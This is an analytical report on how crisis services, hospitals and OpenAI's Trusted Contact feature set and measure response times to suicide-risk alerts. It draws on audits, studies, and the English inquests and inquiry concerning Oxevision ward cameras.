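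The Veterans Crisis Line, which callers reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, also measures how long they wait to speak to a person. Its goal in 2015, when GAO tested the line, was to answer 90% of calls within 30 seconds.

NHS England's 2021 review of mental-health standards set out limits on how long a patient should wait to be seen. A community crisis team should see a patient within four hours of a "very urgent" referral and within 24 hours of an "urgent" one. In an emergency department, the mental-health liaison team should begin a face-to-face assessment within an hour of the referral.

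*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020) is a guideline for researchers who monitor volunteers through phones and wearable devices. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues surveyed a panel that included scientists, clinicians, ethicists and people who had been suicidal. When a volunteer's answer suggests "imminent risk", most of the panel wanted the research team to respond within 24 hours, and a smaller majority wanted a response within 12.

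OpenAI has the shortest target for human review. Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate a "trusted contact", whom the company may notify if the user seems to be at risk. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) that it aims to review these notifications in under an hour.

| Service | Time limit | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988, calls | 2 minutes, then rerouting | Routing to a local centre | A counsellor answers |
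| 988, texts and chats | 5 minutes, then rerouting | Routing to a local centre | A counsellor answers |
| Veterans Crisis Line (2015 goal) | 30 seconds for 90% of calls | Call reaches the line | A responder answers |
| NHS crisis team | 4 hours (very urgent) or 24 hours (urgent) | Referral | Staff see the patient |
| NHS liaison team | 1 hour | Referral within the hospital | Face-to-face assessment begins |
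| Research studies | 24 hours, preferably 12 | Team receives the answer | Team responds |
| OpenAI Trusted Contact | Under 1 hour (an aim) | Not stated | A reviewer has checked the case |

When crisis-line staff answer, they are in contact with the person who needs help. The NHS time limits also require contact. But a research team can meet its time limit by leaving a voicemail, and OpenAI can meet its target before anyone has tried to reach the user.

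### How firm the research consensus is

Nock and colleagues counted agreement of 70% or more as consensus. Of the experts, 94.4% supported the 24-hour limit and 72.2% supported the 12-hour limit. Those percentages match 17 and 13 people out of 18, so the panel would have had no consensus on 12 hours if one fewer expert had chosen it. Both limits are based on expert opinion, without measurements of how delays affect patients. The example in the statement is a team that lacks the staff to read answers between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., which suggests that the 12-hour limit partly reflects the staffing a research group can manage.

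The panel wanted the team to do more than reply promptly. Almost all members (94.4%) thought the team should approach high-risk participants directly and assess their risk. For participants who don't reply, the panel recommended a personal plan that the team and the participant agree in advance, with no second time limit. The panel split evenly on whether the team should ask the emergency services for a welfare check.

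Many studies do less than this. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, cite a review of 59 monitoring studies, 58% of which reported reading incoming answers and intervening. They suspect that the staff and technology required partly explain why more studies don't. *SIMON*, the protocol of a four-week study, gives two reasons for not responding in real time. Experts had not agreed on how to judge a participant's current risk, and phones uploaded their data only when they had a Wi-Fi connection. Delayed uploads would undermine any deadline that starts when the team receives an answer, because the answer might already be a day old.

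Some teams have set much tighter limits. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a study in China, a high-risk answer triggered an automatic message to the researchers, and trained master's students tried to reach the participant within 15 minutes by phone or on the messaging service WeChat. If the participant did not respond within another 15 minutes, the team contacted the parents. Unlike most of the others, this protocol set a separate time limit for when the first attempt failed.

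### What OpenAI has disclosed

In ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, software flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact, and a "small team" of trained people reviews the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The message gives the general reason but nothing from the conversation. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the contact may not be able to respond or reach the user right away and that the feature is not an emergency service.

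The one-hour aim covers only the reviewers' step. OpenAI does not state when the hour begins, and it could meet the aim even if the contact is asleep and reads the message the next morning. The message also leaves out what the user wrote, so the contact knows less than the reviewer did.

OpenAI has not published how many reviewers there are, how many conversations they receive, how often they finish within the hour, how often they decide to notify someone, or how many contacts then reached the user. In September, a spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

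Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether a small team is enough. NPR estimates, from data that OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Suppose that 1% of them have a trusted contact, that the software flags 10% of those people once a week, and that each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewers would receive about 1,000 conversations a week, and the company would need one or two of them working at all times. If 10% had a trusted contact and the software flagged 30% of those, it would need about 45, before allowing for busy periods. Both sets of percentages are invented, and OpenAI could replace them with real ones.

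OpenAI has made a firmer promise about teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. It says it has "committed to" notifying parents of a perceived risk in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran that test. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. A prompt can warrant a crisis resource without warranting a parent alert, so measuring the two alerts against those 251 prompts would overstate the failure rate. But the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

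OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but that may still fall within "several hours". The institute also found that alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and infers that the software weighs an account's history more than the severity of a message. Those accounts had presumably also been linked for longer, so the linking delay could explain this result too. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by linking an account and waiting a week before starting a sensitive conversation.

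A promise to notify parents within an hour of detecting a risk doesn't cover risks that the software misses, so a company could meet the deadline every time and still leave most parents uninformed.

### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

The best evidence that a time target can save lives comes from general medicine. English hospitals have to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of emergency-department patients within four hours of arrival. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated the target's effect on patients in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). Far more patients left just before the four-hour mark than just after it, and the researchers used this bunching to work out how long patients would have stayed without the target.

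The researchers compared the outcomes of everyone who left within a wide band around the four-hour limit with the outcomes expected from the pattern at shorter and longer waits. Comparing only patients who left just before and just after the limit would mislead, because doctors choose whom to hurry. They estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes and cut their deaths within 30 days by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to a ward.

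The extra admissions could have saved lives even without shorter waits. To check, Gruber and colleagues compared types of patient and levels of crowding for which the target had changed waits and admissions by different amounts. Deaths fell where waits had fallen, and did not follow the rise in admissions. The method assumes that, without the target, death rates would have changed smoothly with waiting time, which nobody can verify directly. A 14% fall in deaths is also very large for a 20-minute cut in waits, although that is an average and some patients' waits fell by more. Other research supports the idea that long waits are dangerous. A 2022 study by Jones and colleagues of more than five million admissions in England found about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed.

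Hospitals could stop the clock only when a doctor had decided where the patient should go and the patient had left the department. That usually took test results, a second opinion or a free bed, so managers who wanted to meet the target had to provide them sooner. A mental-health alert system that stops its clock when somebody clicks "accept" doesn't put that pressure on anyone.

The estimate also comes from 2011 to 2013, when English hospitals could still nearly meet the 95% target. They have missed it nationally since 2015, and a service with no realistic chance of meeting a target may respond to it differently.

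### Patients who leave at three hours and fifty minutes

The rush before the limit may also be a sign of departments "hitting the target but missing the point", a possibility raised in the subtitle of Mason and colleagues' *Time Patients Spend in the Emergency Department* (2012). The paper studied 15 English departments between 2003 and 2006. Over those years, a growing share of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, and these patients were more often elderly or in need of admission.

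A cluster of departures at three hours and fifty minutes, just before a four-hour limit, does not show whether the target helped or harmed patients. Some of those patients would otherwise have waited five hours, and the rush helped them. Others may have gone to an unsuitable ward because a bed there was free, or waited until the third hour because staff were busy with people closer to the limit. Similarly, if many reviews in a service's alert log finish just before the deadline, somebody should read those reviews, but the pattern alone is not evidence of cheating.

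From 2001 the government pressed English ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in reported times, along with several ways services made their times look better than they were. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also started the clock at different moments. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far more than real differences between regions could explain.

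Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals also delayed the start of the recorded wait by leaving patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The recorded wait was short because it left out the long wait in the ambulance, which could not go to another call during that time.

Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved sharply, but point out that nobody had audited the data well enough to say how much of the improvement was real. They suggest checking the data independently and making it harder to predict exactly what inspectors will measure, rather than abandoning targets.

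All these tactics have equivalents in an alert system. A manager can raise the threshold, reclassify urgent alerts as routine, or start timing when a reviewer opens the queue. A team can also cut every review short, as in the earlier staffing example. People can do all of this in good faith, since staff who believe that a limit is unreasonable may see reclassifying a doubtful case as common sense.

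### Acknowledged alerts that nobody followed up

Two studies by Hardeep Singh and colleagues at a US veterans' medical centre in Houston and its clinics come closest to testing whether clinicians who acknowledge an alert also act on it. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009) covers scans and X-rays, and *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results in an Electronic Medical Record* (2010) covers four laboratory tests. The record system alerted doctors to abnormal test results and logged whether they opened each alert within two weeks. The researchers then read patients' records, and phoned the clinicians where necessary, to find out whether anyone had followed up the result within about a month.

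| | Imaging | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Not acknowledged within two weeks | 217 (18%) | 119 (10%) |
| No timely follow-up after acknowledgement | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No timely follow-up without acknowledgement | 9.7% | 10.1% |

In both studies, follow-up was missing slightly more often when nobody had opened the alert, but neither difference was statistically significant. The combined gap is about 3 percentage points, which chance could just about explain. Opening an alert may therefore help a little.

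These figures also imply that doctors had opened the alerts for about 138 (81%) of the 171 results without timely follow-up. A manager who checked only unopened alerts would have found about one in five of these failures. About nine in ten unopened alerts concerned patients who did get follow-up, perhaps because the doctor had learned of the result another way.

In the imaging study, alerts sent to two clinicians instead of one had about twice the odds of going unacknowledged and about twice the odds of not being followed up in time. Each clinician may have assumed that the other would act. The odds of a missed follow-up were far lower when the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, although radiologists may have phoned mainly about results that any doctor would have acted on. A mental-health service that posts alerts in a shared channel has the same problem of unclear responsibility, which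 Sona's team tried to solve with its "eyes" emoji.

These results are more than fifteen years old and concern test results, for which a month's delay is sometimes harmless. The step needed after a suicide-risk alert is usually more urgent and more obvious, so fewer reviewers might open one and do nothing. On the other hand, a person in crisis may stop answering the phone, whereas an abnormal scan can still be reviewed later. In REACH VET's early years, staff acknowledged alerts much more often than they contacted patients.

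A prompt response that reaches the person may still change little, and measures of speed and engagement would not show this. Coppersmith and colleagues tested an automated tool, ResourceBot, on 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. When a participant reported some intent to act on those thoughts, the tool appeared in the app, offered crisis services and tried to answer objections to using them. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and replied 87% of the time, but none of them reported using a crisis service afterwards.

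That comparison is a little unfair because the tool appeared at any rating above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so many of the people who saw it may not have needed a crisis line. An earlier trial of a similar approach, used only once per person, found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. But participants also said they did not think the services would help or that they wanted to manage alone, and a quicker message would not have changed that.

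### Speed and quality on crisis lines

Answering a crisis line quickly has a direct benefit, because people who wait too long hang up. Auditors have therefore mostly checked whether calls are answered and how quickly.

GAO tested the Veterans Crisis Line in the summer of 2015. From 119 test calls, it estimated that responders answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds, short of the 90% goal. Four of its 14 test texts received no reply. The following year, the Inspector General of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported that some calls that overflowed to backup centres had gone to voicemail. A phone system can log a voicemail greeting as an answer, so an answer-time standard needs to specify that only calls answered by a person count.

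The Veterans Crisis Line has a unit for "Customers with Complex Needs", which deals with abusive or disruptive callers. To reduce waits, the line began in 2024 to send more of these calls to the main phone line, where most responders did not have the right training, according to *'Complex' Veterans Crisis Line Calls Passed Off to Undertrained Responders* (2025), an article about a GAO report. The change would count as an improvement in the answer-time figures, but the auditors were concerned about harm to both callers and staff.

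In a 2023 report, the VA's Inspector General examined the case of a veteran who died by suicide after exchanging text messages with the Veterans Crisis Line. The Inspector General concluded that the responder had mismanaged the conversation and that the line's later follow-up was deficient, failures that a measure of answer speed would not have detected.

Demand for 988 is still rising. Contacts increased by 23% in the year to September 2025, according to GAO's August 2026 briefing, *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the total in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier. GAO found that the hotlines' performance in the 2025 financial year was generally similar to earlier years, despite cuts to the federal staff who oversee or run them. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent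 despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that average answer times stayed steady for calls but varied widely for texts and chats.

Texts grew fastest, rising by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, compared with 87% for calls and 23% for chats, according to GAO's July 2026 report. Monthly answer rates ranged from about 82% to nearly 100% for texts and from about 70% to 99% for chats, according to Legis1's summary. SAMHSA set local centres a goal of answering more than 90% of both by September 2026, but GAO's data end a year earlier.

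A text line can also meet a response-time target by giving each counsellor several conversations at once. Chats can last most of an hour, as at Open Up, so a person who writes when every counsellor is busy may wait a long time. If a counsellor accepts a second chat, the recorded wait falls to almost nothing, but both people then wait while the counsellor reads and replies to the other. If a reply takes two minutes to write, each person may wait four minutes for it, and the counsellor could confuse the two stories or miss a change of tone.

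Having a counsellor handle two chats at once may still be better than leaving one person unanswered, even if both conversations are slower, particularly when both people are at low risk. Time to answer and answer rate would capture the improvement in access but not any decline in the quality of the conversations. A helpline that allows double chats should also record the gap between replies and how many people stop writing, and should compare safety assessments from single and double chats. It could test a limit of one chat at a time for counsellors helping people at high risk, since those conversations are the longest and hardest.

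Evidence that crisis lines save lives does not show how much speed contributes. Fortune (2026) reports a study that used death certificates to estimate how many young adults would have died by suicide if the 988 crisis line had never launched. Deaths over the line's first two and a half years were about 11% below that estimate. The researchers cannot say that 988 was the only cause. Its launch also brought a shorter number, publicity, about $1.5 billion in funding and more counsellors, so the study cannot separate the effect of faster answers from the effects of these other changes.

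### Timing contact instead of acknowledgement

Response-time targets in mental-health services are best based on the time until staff make contact with the person, provided that staff use the contact to ask about the person's safety. A reviewer cannot make contact just by clicking on an alert, and managers who want more contact have to provide correct phone numbers, text messaging and enough evening staff. Time to acknowledgement is a poor target, though it is still worth recording because it shows whether an alert reached anyone. Time to the first outreach attempt is only a somewhat better target. Sona's clinicians began outreach quickly but reached fewer than half of the people.

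A target for making contact has its own drawback, because meeting it depends on the other person responding. A team that is marked down whenever someone doesn't respond may give up on people who are hard to reach, or count a one-word text as contact. An average time to contact would hide the first problem because it leaves out people who were never reached. A service should instead report the share of all alerts, including those where no one was reached, that led to contact within the time limit.

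When someone doesn't answer, a second time limit should apply to the next decision, as in the Chinese study. Within that limit, the reviewer would have to try another way of reaching the person, escalate, or record why waiting is reasonable. Some alerts need no call, such as those that clinicians in Brenner and colleagues' study attributed to a stable risk, and a target that forced staff to call anyway would waste time. The reviewer's reasons for not calling should count as a valid outcome, provided that someone independent reads a sample of them.

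Services should measure response time from the person's message or answer, so that it includes delays before the alert, such as those at Sona and Cerebral.

How short the limit should be is much less certain. Gruber and colleagues could link minutes of delay to deaths because emergency departments see millions of patients and deaths are fairly common among the sickest. Suicide is too rare for most services to do the same, and there seems to be no good estimate of how a person's risk changes between ten minutes and two hours after a disclosure. The research panel's 12 hours and OpenAI's one hour are both judgements. A very short limit can also leave no time to read the record, and a caller who knows nothing about the person may learn less from the conversation.

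Nobody appears to have compared the effects of stopping the response-time clock at different events in a mental-health service. A trial could give some teams a deadline for acknowledging an alert and others the same deadline for contacting the person, then measure how many people each group reached, how long reviewers spent on each alert and how well independent clinicians rated the conversations. It should also count how often reviewers downgraded an alert, in case the stricter contact deadline led them to reclassify cases as the ambulance services did. OpenAI could provide some of the missing evidence without a trial by publishing, for each flagged conversation, when the user wrote the message, when the review ended and whether the trusted contact reported reaching the user.

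## Inquests, inquiries and the accounts of staff and patients

A nurse on a psychiatric ward can clear an alert in a second by touching a screen. That would meet any acknowledgement target, but someone still has to go to the patient's room. Two inquests in Essex, England, examined the deaths of young patients on wards that had an alert system. Inquests and interviews cover far fewer alerts than the record studies, but they can show what staff did after an alert and sometimes why.

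### How Oxevision works

Oxevision is an infrared camera system that hospitals install near the ceiling of patients' bedrooms. The software estimates a patient's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour and breathing rate from chest movements, according to BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. Staff can also watch up to 15 seconds of clear video. The maker, LIO (formerly Oxehealth), says half of England's mental-health trusts, the public bodies that run these services, have used the system.

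Oxevision also sends alerts to screens and tablets on the ward. In Essex, an alert goes off when a patient has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, and a member of staff must then check on the patient in person. The system cannot take readings in the bathroom, so the alert means only that the patient went in and has not come out. A nurse has to go to the room to learn more, whereas someone reviewing an alert about a questionnaire answer can read the answer.

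Most showers take longer than the three-minute threshold, so the great majority of these alerts probably concern patients who are safe. As an invented example, suppose a ward has 15 patients and each spends more than three minutes in the bathroom four times a day. Staff would receive 60 alerts a day, and at two minutes per visit the checks would take two hours. Staff with that workload might be tempted to skip the walk. The students in Manzey's experiments kept checking unreliable alarms, but each check took them seconds and they had little else to do. Nurses on a busy ward need longer for each check and have other work.

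### Morgan-Rose Hart

On 6 July 2022, staff on a women's ward in Harlow found Morgan-Rose Hart, an 18-year-old detained patient, unresponsive on her bathroom floor. She died six days later. The area coroner, Sonia Hayes, wrote a "prevention of future deaths" report, which coroners in England must write when the evidence at an inquest suggests that other people may die unless somebody acts. The recipients have 56 days to reply.

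*Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023) reports that staff last physically checked on Hart at 14:06. The bathroom alert went off later, and at 15:31 somebody reset it without making the required check. Staff found Hart shortly after 16:20. The jury found that she harmed herself in the roughly 50 minutes after the reset, so the alert had come early enough for a visit to make a difference. The jury also found that staff had muted or reset alerts without following the correct procedure, and that this contributed to her being left alone.

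Staff tried several times to take Hart's vital signs through Oxevision. The display was amber, meaning that she was in the bathroom, and gave no reading, but nobody went to check on her. This resembles automation bias more than alert fatigue, because staff kept returning to the screen when only a visit could tell them whether she was safe. Hayes was also concerned that some staff may have been using the system instead of face-to-face observations, which it was meant only to supplement.

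Nobody knows why the person reset the alert, because the trust could not establish who it was. Staff had been borrowing each other's security passes, the trust had no accurate record of who held them, and somebody had used a visitor's pass that gave access to the nursing office that day. The person may have been worn down by false alerts, may have assumed that a colleague was on the way, or may not have known the rule. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a service cannot choose between them using an alert log that records the time and the screen but no name.

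The failures began well before the alert. When somebody reset it, staff had not checked on Hart in person for 85 minutes. They missed an hourly observation and falsified later entries. Staff responsible for her daily care had also not received information about her history or the signs that she was becoming more unwell. The jury's conclusion was misadventure contributed to by neglect.

### Elise Sebastian

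Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in April 2021, two days after staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust ran both wards. An inquest jury concluded in May 2025 that neglect had contributed to her death.

BBC News reported that the inquest into Elise Sebastian's death heard that the alert system for her room was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes. A solicitor for families at a later public inquiry said that staff had muted alerts, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. The coroner's account, *Elise Sebastian* (Hayes, 2026), is less certain and describes the evidence on whether staff could turn down or mute the alert on the office terminal as disputed. A doctor had turned the volume down on the ward in an incident unrelated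 to the death. Hayes's times also imply that Sebastian was alone for a shorter period, about 19 minutes, since Oxevision's images showed her entering her room at about 18:10 and staff found her at about 18:29.

The jury named two main factors that probably caused the death. One was poor observation, due to low staffing and false records. The other was that Sebastian could get into her room, in an isolated part of the ward, and staff had not considered what this meant for her observation level. Staff were supposed to keep her in sight constantly while she was there. The jury did not name a muted alert as a main factor.

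Under the observation plan, one member of staff had to make about 66 observations in an hour, or one every 55 seconds, including the walk between patients. Hayes calls this "not logistically possible" and says that managers knew staffing was too low. Even a conscientious member of staff would have missed some observations.

Staff recorded Sebastian as present in the communal area at 18:10 and 18:20, when the camera showed that she was in her bedroom. A manager reading the log would have wrongly concluded that one person could manage the observations. The trust's investigators did not notice the false entries, although the camera's timings were available. Fifteen months later, staff at the same trust falsified Hart's records.

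Sebastian's ward was part of an Oxevision pilot, but its Wi-Fi was unreliable and not all staff had training in the system. Managers overseeing the introduction had told wards to have someone watch the fixed monitor in the office until the Wi-Fi worked, but nobody did so on this ward. They had also asked staff to file an incident report for each fault, but did not ask why no reports were arriving. When a network fails, staff can mistake a lack of alerts for a sign that patients are safe, so a service needs some way to tell the difference.

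### Alert handling and the other failures

The table separates what went wrong with the alerts from the other failures that Hayes and the two juries described.

| | Morgan-Rose Hart, July 2022 | Elise Sebastian, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Somebody reset it without the required check | Witnesses disagreed about whether staff could mute it |
| Technology | No readings from the bathroom | Wi-Fi faults, and some staff without training |
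| Observations | No physical check for over two hours | No constant watch in the bedroom, as her plan required |
| Records | Staff falsified entries | Staff falsified entries |
| Staffing | No finding on staff numbers | About 66 observations an hour for one person |
| Trust's own investigation | Left out how staff had observed her | Did not notice the false entries |

The case for blaming alert handling is strong for Hart but weak for Sebastian. A better alert system would have done little about the false records or the shortage of staff. The false records would also have led a study that used these wards' observation sheets to the wrong conclusion about whether alerts worked.

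In Hart's case, the trust told the inquest that it was an early adopter of a new NHS process for investigating safety incidents. However, its report was late and incomplete, and witnesses described pressure to sign it off. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body's *Mental health* (2026) has since provided a worked example of an investigation under the new process, about a person who self-harmed on an adult ward. It considers how hospitals can keep such patients safe while respecting their dignity and human rights.

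Inquests like these can show how a check fails by establishing the order of events. Hart's inquest showed that a reset can remove the prompt for a visit before anyone has made one. But inquests cannot show how often this happens, because they examine only deaths. If a ward had 50 bathroom alerts a day and staff skipped one check in five, they would skip about 3,650 a year. Almost all of those omissions would cause no harm and so would never come before an inquest. Two deaths at one trust therefore cannot establish whether the practice is common across England or confined to a few badly run wards.

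A service could use evidence such as corridor camera footage to check whether someone entered the room around the time of each reset. It should not rely on observation sheets for this.

### The Lampard Inquiry and the call to stop using the system

The Lampard Inquiry is a public inquiry into at least 2,000 deaths among patients of NHS mental-health services in Essex from 2000 to 2023. Its chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, can make interim recommendations. In December 2025, lawyers for the patient-led campaign Stop Oxevision asked her to recommend that the Essex trust safely halt its use of Oxevision in all bedrooms within three months, pending her final report. Law firms acting for bereaved families supported the request, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

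Campaigners and families say that staff rely on the cameras in place of human checks and that constant monitoring can do harm. Tammy Smith's daughter, Sophie Alderman, died in an Essex hospital in August 2022, aged 27. Smith told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. Alderman feared being spied on, and Smith said there was no clear record that she had understood or agreed to the camera. Smith said no family should have to wonder whether a relative died expecting help from an alert "that no-one answered".

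Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, responded to these criticisms at a hearing in October 2025. She accepted that the system might not suit everyone and that filming a patient around the clock was "possibly" a very significant invasion of privacy. But she said the system had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. She cited 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm.

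That figure has the opposite limitation to the inquests, because it counts apparent successes and leaves out failures. It would be more informative alongside the total number of alerts and the number of serious incidents in which staff got no useful warning. It also depends on someone's judgement of what would have happened without the system, since nurses might have found some of those patients on their normal rounds.

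The trust told BBC News at the time of the October hearings that it always used Oxevision together with clinical assessment and patients' consent. Other evidence casts doubt on that claim. In March 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, ordered the trust to compensate a patient for failings in its use of the system. Stop Oxevision reports that documents disclosed to the inquiry include a 2025 review that found only "limited assurance" about consent.

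After the ombudsman's decision, the trust considered pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. It kept the system but changed its policy, so that a camera now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent. The change addresses an important part of the families' complaint, but it does not affect what staff do after an alert. It could also add a new risk, because on a ward where only some rooms have alerts, staff have to remember which patients the system is not monitoring.

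In July 2026, the inquiry heard from Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, two statisticians at the University of Oxford whom it had asked to appraise the scientific evidence for Oxevision, supplying them with 45 papers. At the hearing (transcript in Lampard Inquiry, 2026), they explained that comparing a ward before and after it installs cameras gives weaker evidence than comparing it with similar wards over the same period, because other things may change at the same time, such as how staff give medication. Comparing only two wards is also weak, because one might have a staffing problem that the other lacks, so Donnelly recommended several wards in each group.

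Regression to the mean makes the problem worse if managers install cameras after an unusually bad year. It accounted for most of the fall in admissions among veterans flagged by REACH VET. The statisticians also warned against accepting a paper's conclusions just because it has passed peer review.

The National Survivor User Network, run by people with experience of mental ill-health, argued in *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) that every setting should stop using the technology immediately. In early October, Lampard said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) suggested that an announcement might be near.

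The safety case for a halt depends mostly on whether the cameras lead staff to visit patients less. If they do, a halt could make wards safer even though some alerts are useful. If staff would have missed the same checks anyway, a halt would remove a warning without replacing it. Hayes's concern about Hart's ward supports the first possibility, but Sebastian's ward had too few staff to make the checks with or without cameras. The privacy argument is separate, since a patient can reasonably object to a bedroom camera even if it works.

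### What the research on ward cameras shows

*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of evidence on all kinds of surveillance technology in psychiatric wards. It includes 32 studies up to September 2024, nine of them on patient-monitoring camera systems like Oxevision. The others covered ordinary video monitoring, body-worn cameras, location trackers and wearable sensors. The review team included five researchers with personal experience of mental-health care, some of whom had been in hospital.

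The team rated 16 of the 32 studies as low quality, five as medium and 11 as high. Results on self-harm, violence, quality of care and cost were weak or inconsistent, and the team concluded there was not enough evidence that these technologies achieve their aims. Nine studies disclosed a conflict of interest. In some, a surveillance company had paid for the project or helped to carry it out, and in others, authors worked for the company.

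In a 2020 study especially relevant to Hart's case, Barrera and colleagues tested whether nurses could safely carry out observations from the office through Oxevision instead of going to the room, a practice that can leave a patient without a visit for hours. The study is weak evidence for this practice because it covered a single acute ward for men and Griffiths and colleagues rated it as low quality. Griffiths and colleagues also noted that Barrera and colleagues had listed an affiliation with a technology company but had not declared it as a conflict of interest.

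A trust needs a stronger justification for putting a camera in a detained patient's bedroom than for buying routine equipment such as a thermometer, and by late 2024 the research did not provide one. This lack of good evidence does not show that cameras do nothing. A conflict of interest does not make a result wrong either, and a company is often the only organisation willing to pay for a first trial. The review also excluded dementia wards, so it cannot settle Cozens's point about falls there.

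### The dispute over the Broadmoor study

For *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology* (2023), Dewa, Broyd and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in the south of England. The interviews were about Oxevision and took place between December 2022 and March 2023.

Most of the patients preferred the camera to physical checks. For these checks, staff came to the bedroom window every 15 minutes, and patients complained that the noise and torchlight woke them at night. Many patients still found the camera intrusive. Some changed clothes in the bathroom to avoid it, and one was embarrassed that staff might have seen him naked. Most staff liked the system but did not want it to replace physical checks. They mentioned poor Wi-Fi and unreliable readings. Some, especially temporary staff, were unsure what they were supposed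 to do with the system.

Several people also talked about a patient who had died in a room with Oxevision. Some patients said it had failed to detect that he was becoming more unwell, and one thought he had been in a blind spot. A nurse said the system later helped establish when he died. These recollections, some of them second-hand, cannot establish what happened. They do fit the Essex inquests in one respect, since camera images failed to protect Sebastian but later gave investigators accurate times for her movements.

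The patients who took part were not typical of people in crisis. They had been at Broadmoor for nearly three years on average, 10 of the 12 were on rehabilitation wards, and all were well enough to consent. Patients who had spent less time in the hospital were more likely to complain about the cameras. On an acute ward, where many patients are newly admitted and frightened, patients could well have more negative opinions of them.

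Two critics, Porter and Edwards, later published a comment on the study, which Stop Oxevision lists among its papers. The researchers answered in Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*. According to the reply, the critics objected that the study:

- misrepresented what the camera does, by repeating staff reassurances that it did not record all the time
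- did not seek ethical approval
- recommended a trial in which Oxevision would replace in-person checks

Dewa and colleagues reply to the point about recording that they had to report what participants told them. That is true, but researchers can also tell readers whether a participant's statement is correct. Patients were relying on such statements to decide how to behave in their own bedrooms, so it matters whether staff were right.

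The disagreement about ethics is partly about terminology. Dewa and colleagues say that they did seek approval, and that an official decision tool classed the project as a service evaluation, not research. They say the hospital's research department confirmed this and all participants gave informed consent. They do not, however, describe an ethics committee reviewing the study.

The critics' objection to replacing physical checks is stronger than Dewa and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers say in their reply that they suggested only a feasibility study comparing Oxevision with and without physical checks, but a camera would still have replaced the checks for patients in one group. The 2023 paper also suggested varying the interval between checks, for example to 30 or 60 minutes. That would be a safer way to start and would address the harm patients described from being woken every 15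 minutes.

### Why junior doctors dismiss alerts

Ward records seldom explain why somebody dismissed an alert. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals, held between August 2024 and March 2025. The alerts mostly concerned medicines and routine procedures, so the doctors were not deciding whether to check on a suicidal patient.

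Newton and colleagues found that alerts went wrong for the doctors in three ways. Sometimes the doctors did not notice an alert because alerts had become part of the background. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest. At other times they read it properly but found it exhausting to interpret. Many did not feel fatigued when they dismissed a familiar alert by its appearance, and regarded this as efficient.

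The usual measures of alert fatigue can mislead because the doctors who feel most tired may not be the ones who miss warnings. Reading every alert can be more tiring than dismissing each one within a second, but it makes a missed warning less likely. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as counting overrides. Their answers would help a service find out which alerts are a burden, but would not reveal every failure, because doctors cannot report warnings they did not notice.

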